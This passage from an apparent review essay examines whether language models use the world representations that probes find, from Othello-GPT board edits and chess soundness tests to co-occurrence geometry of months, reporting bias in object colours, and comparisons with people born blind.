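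Even a precise method of removing a property also removes whatever is correlated with it. Projecting latitude out of a city's hidden state would also remove much of its information about climate, and the loss of either could make predictions worse. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the model ignores the property, because later layers can rebuild what was removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the twelve parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points.

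### Editing an Othello board

Changing a property is more informative than removing it, because the researcher can predict what the model should do next. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest example with Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves such as "E3". In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole game so far.

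The model started from random weights and was given neither a board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. It had not memorised the games. When Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

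A nonlinear probe on the model's seventh layer got 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong, compared with 26 per cent for the same probe on an untrained network. To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues chose one square to change, for example from white to black, and adjusted the hidden state at the last move in small steps until the probe reported the new board. They did this at a chosen layer and every layer above it, since attention would otherwise bring back information from the unedited moves.

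If the edited board has N legal moves, the model's top N predictions should be exactly those moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports results for 1,000 test cases. Scored against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors (illegal moves plus missing legal ones) without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, so the model can't have been recalling a similar game.

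Nanda and colleagues then found the simpler code of "mine", "yours" and "empty". A linear probe for black and white had failed because a disc is black in two cases: it is mine and black is to move, or it is yours and white is to move. No weighted sum can compute this combination, but a nonlinear probe can, so the original probe had been doing part of the work itself. With the new labels, a linear probe was enough, and an edit required only adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden state:

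h′ = h + αd

Here d is the direction and α sets the size of the change. This change left 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty", which erases a disc, left 0.02 errors.

These edits are better evidence than the transplant that emptied a beaker in Alchemy. They move the hidden state along the direction the probe reads, and they change the model's predictions to fit a specific new board, whereas the transplant only made the model avoid one beaker.

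The model's internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. In the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough at that stage, since an empty square is more likely to be a legal move by then. But editing the board late in the game still worked, with 0.11 errors, so the model may combine the board with shortcuts.

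### From board games to ordinary text

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes these experiments as evidence about language models in general. It discusses whether such a model can update its internal representations as the world changes, and calls Othello-GPT "a compelling affirmative example". Othello-GPT does show that predicting the next symbol can be enough for a network to form and use a representation of something it has never observed.

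But Othello-GPT is a language model only in a technical sense. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), it has 25 million parameters and a vocabulary of 60 moves. Every prediction it made in training depended on the board. In ordinary text, few words depend on what is in a particular box, so tracking the contents of boxes improves a model's predictions much less. Llama also has to represent thousands of other things in the same hidden states.

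Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT's eight layers are too few to update the board one move at a time in games of up to 60 moves, so it must work out each board in some other way. It is therefore not evidence that a model can update a state one event at a time. The Othello results make it plausible that a pretrained model could use an internal map of cities or colours, but each such claim needs its own intervention experiment.

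### Forcing an illegal move

A low error rate on ordinary games doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the rules. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, cite an argument by Vafa and colleagues (2024) that even a completely wrong model can predict the next step with high accuracy. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole sequences to test whether a model distinguishes between the same histories as the system that produced its data. A chess model, for instance, should allow the same continuations after two different openings that lead to the same position. The models they tested failed. Their method works only for systems with finitely many states, and it needs a probability cut-off above which a continuation counts as allowed.

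Balogh and Jelasity avoid the cut-off by searching for a counterexample. They call a model sound if its preferred move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves, so a single illegal move proves it unsound. They trained 24 models of 86 million parameters on lists of chess moves and had each play black against programs that make only legal moves. The most effective program picked the move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

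None of the 24 models was sound. Those trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time in ordinary tests. Yet the program forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against one of them, which was trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games. Against the same kind of model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 38 per cent of games, but in 86 per cent when each game began with 30 random moves by each side. Many models also became unreliable once a game was longer than any in their training data, although the rules for how chess pieces move don't depend on the length of the game.

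A model that represents the board but uses it imperfectly could also fail in these ways, so Balogh and Jelasity tested whether the model's moves depend on the board it represents. They trained linear probes to read the position, then had the opposing program choose whichever move made the probe's reading most wrong. If the model chose its moves from the position that the probe reads, this should have caused many illegal replies. The model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal reply in 54 per cent of games against this program, compared with 67 per cent against random play. Only 14 per cent of the illegal replies to the program would have been legal on the board that the probe read, so a misread board rarely explains them.

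Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes extract have no causal role in most of the models. That goes further than their evidence, because they probed only the last layer, where a model may have finished using the board. Li and colleagues, by contrast, edited Othello-GPT from an earlier layer upward. Making the same kind of edit in the middle layers of the chess models would show whether the two games really differ.

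### A correct reading beside a wrong answer

A probe may recover the right answer from a language model that gives a wrong one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models a list that paired eight nouns with eight action words, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The pairs changed in every trial, so the models could not have learned them in training.

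Fourteen models made enough errors to analyse. On the trials that a model got wrong, a linear probe recovered the correct action 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing at random among the eight listed actions. Scores ranged from about chance to 65 per cent. When the list stayed the same but the question asked about a different noun, the probe's answer usually changed to match, so the probe was not just reading the most recent action.

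They then tried to correct the errors. Whenever the probe disagreed with the model, they shifted the hidden state away from the average for the model's answer and towards the average for the probe's answer. The method did not require knowing the right answer. In a version with six pairs, accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 17 points, while shifts of the same size in random directions corrected few errors. The method also turned between 3 and 36 per cent of the right answers wrong. In a separate test on four small models, with the layer fixed in advance, it corrected at most 19 per cent of errors.

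So the output responds to a direction that the probe identifies, but in the original run that information did not determine the answer. This does not show that the model knew the answer and lost it in its last step, as Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) explain in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. It answers A every time, yet a probe could identify B as correct on every error. The same information is still present in B's score, but the model compares the scores badly, like the small Qwen3 that answered YES to everything.

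They tested this on the fully trained Pythia-1.4B by fitting one classifier to the last hidden state and another to the model's scores for the possible answers. On 193 errors, the hidden-state classifier was right 14 per cent of the time and the score classifier 18 per cent, so the hidden state had no detectable advantage. The comparison used only 20 training examples per answer, so it could have missed a modest advantage. The data for this comparison are not yet public.

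These results concern only pairs that the text states outright. In the same paper, probes on the boxes task recovered a box's initial contents, as stated in the text, 54 to 87 per cent of the time, but its contents after the operations at most 29 per cent of the time. This agrees with Tang and colleagues, who found no running inventory, and it means that the successful repairs are not evidence about whether the model tracks changes.

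### Steering where a readout finds nothing

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the opposite case, where adding a direction changes the model's output even though a readout does not recover the answer. The directions are called function vectors. To make one for naming capitals, Nadaf averaged a model's hidden states over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without them. Adding this difference to the hidden state for a new country should make the model name its capital. The readout was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to hidden states from earlier layers.

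Nadaf tested six models on twelve tasks, giving 72 combinations. In ten of them, steering worked but the right answer was hardly ever among the lens's top ten words at any layer. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering succeeded 88 per cent of the time, while the lens reached 5.6 per cent at best. A nonlinear probe with a control task could read the answer in five of these ten.

Three of the remaining five involve naming an object's colour. The probe put the right colour in its top ten 82 to 88 per cent of the time, but the control with shuffled labels did at least as well, because ten guesses cover most of the common colours. The probe therefore had little chance of passing, and the test can't show whether these hidden states contain information about an object's colour.

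The comparison with the lens also favors steering, which counts as a success if the answer appears anywhere in five generated tokens, whereas the lens has to pick out a particular token. More importantly, the lens read hidden states from runs without the added vector. Its best score for capitals in Llama came at the last layer, where the lens is essentially the model's own output, so the unsteered model wasn't about to produce the expected token either. The vector seems to supply an instruction such as "name the capital" rather than the word "Paris", and Nadaf reaches the same conclusion. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can use a fact no probe can read, though it does show that successful steering isn't enough to establish what a direction represents.

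### Colours, places and dates

The colour evidence from Abdou and colleagues and from Loyola and colleagues consists of probe scores and similarity tables, which don't show whether any model uses the arrangement of colours when it writes. Nadaf's colour vectors don't show this either, because they make a model name an object's colour and don't point from one colour to another.

Merullo and colleagues came closer to a test of visual knowledge when they fed vectors computed from photographs into GPT-J. GPT-J used those vectors to name animals. But the map that produced them was trained on captioned pictures, so it may have turned a photograph of a cat into something close to the vector for "cat". GPT-J could then name the animal without knowing anything about how cats look.

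The interventions on places and dates are Gurnee and Tegmark's edits to single neurons in Llama-2. Changing one neuron changed the decade the model gave for a song, film or book, which is the most direct causal result for any of these properties. But the prompt ended just before the decade, so the neuron may only make certain digits more likely. The evidence would be more convincing if the same change also altered which of two songs the model said was older. Their results for place are weaker still, since one of the space neurons seems to respond to climate. There is better evidence that models use directions for emotions and pain, because adding those directions changed the models' behavior.

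An Othello-style edit could test whether a model uses the geometry of colour. In a sentence about a red scarf, researchers could shift the hidden state at "red" halfway towards yellow, along the directions found by a CIELAB probe. A model that uses the arrangement of colours should then describe the scarf as orange, while one that has only separate labels for red and yellow should split its predictions between the two. The same method would work for latitude. After an edit that moves Lisbon to 60 degrees north, the model should predict colder winters, longer summer days and a shorter distance to Oslo. If only the winters changed, the probe would have found a representation of climate rather than latitude.

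## How can text alone carry perceptual structure, and what does it leave out?

Text is the only place a text-only model could have learned the arrangements that probes find, whether or not it uses them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of how this happens. If how often two words occur near each other depends only on the distance between the times or places they name, the vectors learned from those frequencies must take a regular shape, such as a circle for the months or an open curve for the years.

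### Why the months form a circle

The theory starts from a table with one row and one column for every word. The entry for words i and j compares how often they occur near each other (Pᵢⱼ) with how often they would do so by chance (PᵢPⱼ):

M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

The entry is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they appear together more often. Methods such as word2vec approximately compress this table using its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the multiplication scales the list. Each leading eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue, supplies one coordinate of the learned word vectors.

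The twelve months can be numbered from 0 to 11. If the entry for two months depends only on the gap d between them, counted the short way round the year, then January and March have the same entry as October and December. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the table *circulant*.

To find an eigenvector, give month i the number cos(30° · i), which makes one full wave over the year. Multiplying by the table replaces each month's number with a weighted sum over all twelve. The months d places before and after month i have the same weight, c(d), and their numbers add up to a simple product:

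cos(30°(i + d)) + cos(30°(i − d)) = 2 · cos(30° · i) · cos(30° · d)

Every term of the sum therefore contains cos(30° · i), and the result is the original wave multiplied by

λ₁ = Σ c(d) · cos(30° · d)

where the sum runs over all twelve months. The sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and a wave with n cycles a year has λₙ = Σ c(d) · cos(30° · n · d). As an invented example, let the entry be 1 for a month with itself and halve with every month of distance:

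| Cycles per year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The wave with zero cycles gives every month the same number, so it can't tell them apart. The next eigenvalue belongs to the cosine and sine with one cycle, so the two coordinates that best separate the months are

(r · cos(30° · i), r · sin(30° · i)), with r = √(1.98 / 6) = 0.57

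The points for the months lie on a circle in calendar order. Symmetry alone guarantees only waves; the circle also requires neighbouring months to co-occur more often than distant ones. If each month occurred mostly with the one opposite it in the year, waves with an even number of cycles would dominate, and January and July would land on the same point.

In the co-occurrence table for English Wikipedia, the entries for pairs of months fall off roughly exponentially with the gap between them, and the vectors computed from the full table form a circle. "May" is out of place because of its other meaning, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the axes. The hidden states of Gemma 2 2B also form a circle when each month follows the words "The month of the year is". When the prompt is only the month's name, "May" stays out of place at every layer, but with the longer prompt it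 moves towards the circle from layer to layer. This correction depends on context, which pairwise counts can't supply.

Years don't wrap around, so their vectors form an open curve, again made of waves. For the 48 contiguous US states, the vectors' leading coordinates change gradually across the map. This would explain why linear probes can read dates and locations, including from static embeddings, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each additional wave improves the fit. In an idealised case, the bound on a probe's squared error shrinks as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is now the number of coordinates the probe may use.

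### Deleting the pairs of months

The months might form a circle simply because writers often list them together. To test this, Karkada and colleagues set every entry for a pair of months in the co-occurrence table to zero, the value expected by chance. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but deleting those sentences would also have changed how often "December" occurs near "snow". They then computed a vector of 1,000 numbers for each of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the original values of the entries set to zero.

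Other words had filled the gap. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word i a season tᵢ in which it is most common:

P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here t is the time of year and g is a bump that peaks at zero. Averaged over the year, how often two seasonal words co-occur depends only on the gap between their seasons. The table therefore contains the same circular pattern thousands of times, and setting 144 entries to zero hardly changes its leading eigenvectors. Compression also matters, because vectors with enough numbers to reproduce the whole table would reproduce the zeros too.

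A smaller experiment supports this explanation. A table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the pairs of months, still produced the circle. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order. The seasonal words are a concrete example of how text can carry structure that no sentence states.

The proofs cover word embeddings, not transformers. Karkada and colleagues show that the predicted shapes appear in Gemma, but they don't derive them from how the model learns, and they didn't retrain a language model on text without the pairs of months. Even for word embeddings, the simplest version of the theory assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia table has some. They prove a weaker version that allows for negative eigenvalues, but their predictions of the shapes' overall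 size are usually inaccurate. They also mention the colour wheel as another likely case but don't test it. Colour words may fit the theory less well than months do, because phrases such as "black and white" bring together colours that look nothing alike.

### From circles to trees

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the theory to hierarchies such as owl, bird and animal. They measure the distance between two words by the number of steps separating them in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. On average, the association between two words falls roughly exponentially with this distance.

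A small example uses a matrix of association strengths for *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish*, in that order. The invented entries are 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for two plants or two animals, and 0.1 for a plant with an animal. The eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1) separates plants from animals and has eigenvalue 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2. The eigenvector (1, −1, 0, 0) separates flowers from trees and has eigenvalue 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The broad division has a larger eigenvalue than the finer one whenever words are more strongly associated within groups than between them.

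Nava and Wyart tested this on many trees of 15 words each. In word2vec-style embeddings, the leading directions matched the prediction much better than they did with shuffled labels. The same was true of the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to turn its last hidden state into scores for words. The tests used these vectors rather than hidden states and left out ambiguous words, so they provide little evidence about how the model handles a hierarchy in context.

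Park and colleagues had argued that language models arrange concepts this way because it is useful, for instance so that changing a bird into a fish leaves "animal" untouched. Nava and Wyart reproduced the pattern behind that account from the co-occurrence model alone, and concluded that the arrangement may be useful for a model's function but is not driven by it. The first claim is fair, but the second goes too far. Co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, but training could also strengthen the pattern because it helps prediction.

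### What people born blind know about appearances

People who have never seen are a natural comparison for language models, since they too must learn about colour without looking. Much of what they know resembles what sighted people know. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults give virtually indistinguishable judgements of how close words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning, and that blind children and adults use colour words appropriately. Blind adults' brains also respond differently to "rainbow" than to an abstract word such as "freedom", so blind adults don't seem to treat visual words as merely abstract.

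The gaps appear in finer details. In a study by Kim and colleagues, described in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Blind and sighted people also differed on animals in other tests. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that they disagreed more about similarities among birds and among mammals than among places. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind participants listed fewer perceptual features for animals. Ilharco and colleagues' results for BERT were similarly coarse.

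*Haptic Compensation* also cites Connolly and colleagues, who found that most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately. But they didn't use colour when asked to sort fruits and vegetables into groups. A person can evidently know a fact about colour without relying on it, much as a probe can detect a property that a model doesn't use.

Word statistics predict some of what blind people know. In *Embodied language of emotions*, Italian speakers associated emotions with parts of the body, and the researchers compared the answers with how closely the words were related in a static embedding model. The correlation was 0.38 for people born blind and 0.29 for sighted people, a significant difference. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* found that blind people were faster than sighted people to recognise words with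 many close neighbours in such a model. Both results suggest that blind people draw more on patterns in language than sighted people do. But a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only 14 per cent of the variation, and neither study is about colour.

Language can also preserve associations with colour when vision is limited. Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021), in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, asked 64 colour-blind men and 66 other men to match twelve colours with emotions. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.82 when the colours appeared as words and 0.80 when they appeared as patches. But colour-blind men still see many colour differences, so this is weaker evidence than a study of people born blind would be.

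The comparison shows that a learner can acquire much of this knowledge without sight, but not that text is enough, because blind people can also touch a banana, feel the warmth of a fire and ask questions. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* describes their knowledge of colour as coming from bodily experience and the other senses as well as language.

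### Writers leave out the obvious

If text records the world, it does so selectively. People rarely state what they expect a reader to know, so they write "green banana" when a banana is unripe and plain "banana" when it is yellow. This tendency is called *reporting bias*. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is 332 per cent more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google Books, or more than four times as frequent. (The title alludes to Bender and Koller's octopus, since octopuses can't see colour.)

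Paik and colleagues built the CoDa dataset to measure the effect. They chose 521 common objects and asked online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how often each object comes in each of the eleven basic colours. The workers saw only the object's name. The researchers then divided the objects into those with one typical colour, such as carrots, those with two to four, such as apples, and those that can be any colour, such as cars.

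For text, they counted how often each colour word comes shortly before the object's name. For BERT-sized text-only models, they used prompts such as "Most bananas are ___" and kept the best of their templates for each object. The lower rows give the percentage of objects for which the top colour is right:

| | One typical colour | Two to four colours | Any colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 198 | 208 | 115 |
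| Mentions with a colour word (%) | 5.6 | 9.7 | 20.3 |
| Counts in Google Books | 43.9 | 30.3 | 33.9 |
| RoBERTa | 42.9 | 33.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-2 | 40.4 | 29.8 | 40.0 |
| ALBERT | 34.3 | 26.9 | 35.7 |

The second row is good evidence of reporting bias. Writers mention the colour of objects like cars nearly four times as often as that of objects like carrots, which have one typical colour. On objects with one typical colour, the models did no better than counting, even with the most favourable template. Their colour rankings also agreed more with the counts (an average correlation of 0.63) than with people's ratings (0.40 to 0.43). Some of that agreement may reflect colour words that are common everywhere, such as "black" and "white".

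The evidence that omission harms the models is weaker. If it did, the counts and the models should do much worse on objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, than on objects that can be any colour, such as cars. But the average rank correlation between the counts and people's ratings was almost the same for both groups, at 0.42 for single-colour objects and 0.44 for any-colour objects. For RoBERTa, the figures were 0.48 and 0.53, with large variation between objects. The percentages in the table can't be used to settle this, because it is easier to name the top colour of an object that has only one. Paik and colleagues nevertheless concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone.

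### Yellow bananas at 175 billion parameters

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, put the same objects to much larger text-only models. They used a single template, "It is known that most bananas have the color ___", either on its own or after five worked examples. These are the results for the 198 objects with one typical colour:

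| Model | Parameters (billions) | Right, no examples (%) | Right, five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.35 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 30.8 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 39.9 | 53.5 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 71.2 | 82.3 |
| PaLM | 8 | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| PaLM | 62 | 44.4 | 73.2 |
| PaLM | 540 | 53.0 | 80.8 |

The largest models scored nearly 40 points above the 43.9 per cent from counting, though the sizes of the GPT-3 models are outside estimates. Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors and judged only one, a red picnic basket, a clear mistake. The 2021 claim that text imposes an inherent limit was therefore wrong for this task, since the limit applied to small models.

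The large models still followed word counts, but they had also learned something else. With five worked examples, the correlation between GPT-3's rankings and the counts was 0.50 at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.53 at 175 billion, while the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.35 to 0.60. The examples also helped PaLM a lot, probably in part by making clear that the question is about typical colours.

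Liu and colleagues suggest two ordinary explanations. A large model may remember longer passages that state an object's colour, or it may have learned that "most" calls for the typical case. The first is quite plausible because the counts include only colour words that come before the object, as in "yellow banana", and miss statements like "bananas are yellow". Writers put a colour before a noun mainly to pick out an unusual object, so reporting bias should be worst in the phrases that were counted. A large enough model can learn an object's typical colour from occasional explicit statements, such as those in children's books or encyclopedias.

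The task is also narrow. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model can learn that carrots are orange without learning that orange lies between red and yellow. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) used a finer test with 71 colours. GPT-4 rated how strongly each colour goes with a concept, and its ratings correlated strongly with people's. But GPT-4 was also trained on images, so its success can't be credited to text alone.

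### Does training on images help?

Paik and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes to predict an object's colours from models' frozen representations. With 311 training objects, the average correlation with people's colour ratings for new objects was 0.64 for CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and 0.55 for the best text-only model. With 13 training objects, the gap was only 0.03.

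However, CLIP's training text was also different. A caption describes what is in a picture, so it may mention colours that a novelist would leave out. Hagström and Johansson separated the effect of images from that of text by training BERT further on the captions and questions used to train multimodal models, without the images. On a test of the typical colours of 109 objects, the best model was a multimodal one that generates visual features from the text before it answers. A text-only BERT trained further on the text used for LXMERT, a multimodal model, came second, ahead of LXMERT itself. This training greatly improved the text-only models, either because the text has less reporting bias or because it resembles the test.

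For models of this size, much of the apparent benefit of images may come from the accompanying text, although the multimodal models were tested without images. CLIP and the large text-only models were tested differently on CoDa, so comparing their scores can't establish whether images would still help at the scale of GPT-3.

Images can link a word to a particular scene, which text alone can't do. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models on transcripts of children's conversations with notes about the surroundings. They used unrelated tokens for "book" in the notes and "book" in speech, so the models had to learn the connection. A book in the scene made the spoken word "book" more predictable, and simple co-occurrence couldn't fully explain the effect. The same happened when image patches replaced the notes. Predicting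 the next token is therefore enough to learn such links when the data include both the words and the scenes they refer to, but a text-only model gets only the words.

### Ratings of the senses

People can state an object's typical colour more easily than they can say how strongly they experience "thunder" through hearing or "velvet" through touch. Psychologists measure this *sensorimotor strength* by asking people to rate words, for example from 0 to 5, for each sense and for movements of different parts of the body. Researchers can give a language model the same instructions and compare its ratings with people's.

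Models have reproduced many kinds of human word ratings, but *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work by Xu and colleagues suggesting that they struggle with ratings of sensorimotor strength when the words appear without context. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) see comparisons between model and human ratings as a way to distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses. If a text-only model matches one kind of human rating and misses another, the second kind probably depends more on experience.

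That inference needs care, since a model may also give poor ratings because it uses the scale badly. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions another study in which fine-tuning on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance. As with a trained probe, the information may already have been in the model or may have come from the human ratings. Testing the fine-tuned model on words unlike any in its training ratings, and comparing it with static embeddings fitted to the same ratings, would help distinguish these possibilities.

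### The world, or how people talk about it?

These results can be read in two ways. Text may transmit real structure, such as the order of the seasons, which a model then recovers. Or a model may learn only how people talk, with any resemblance to the world a by-product. *Language writ large* is closer to the second reading. It argues that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding and suggests that their coherence may come from constraints inherent in human language at scale.

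For the months, knowledge of how people write is hard to separate from knowledge of the world. People mention skiing near the word "December" because winter brings snow, at least in the places that most English Wikipedia articles are about. The seasons therefore affect the word patterns that shape the vectors, and a model that learns those patterns also learns something true about the year.

When people's interests distort the written record, we can test whether a model's vectors follow the world or the writing about it. In Karkada and colleagues' vectors for the years, the smooth curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia discusses those years so much, so here the vectors follow the writing. Loyola and colleagues found that models' colour terms agree better between languages than with human vision, which also suggests that models follow the writing. Models' knowledge of the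 typical colours of objects doesn't settle the question, because large models could have learned it from the occasional sentence that states an object's colour.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes using measurable differences between models to judge whether grounding matters. If a text-only model and one with sensory input learn the same representations, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for the question at hand. By that standard, grounding seems to matter little for the typical colour of carrots and more for ratings of sensory experience, where text-only models do worse.

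A more direct test would repeat the month-deletion experiment with a full language model. Researchers could remove from the training data every passage that mentions both bananas and a colour, retrain the model and ask what colour most bananas are. If it still answered "yellow", it would have inferred the colour from other things people write about bananas, just as the order of the months can be inferred from mentions of snow and beaches. If it could no longer answer, its earlier success would have depended on text that states the colour directly.
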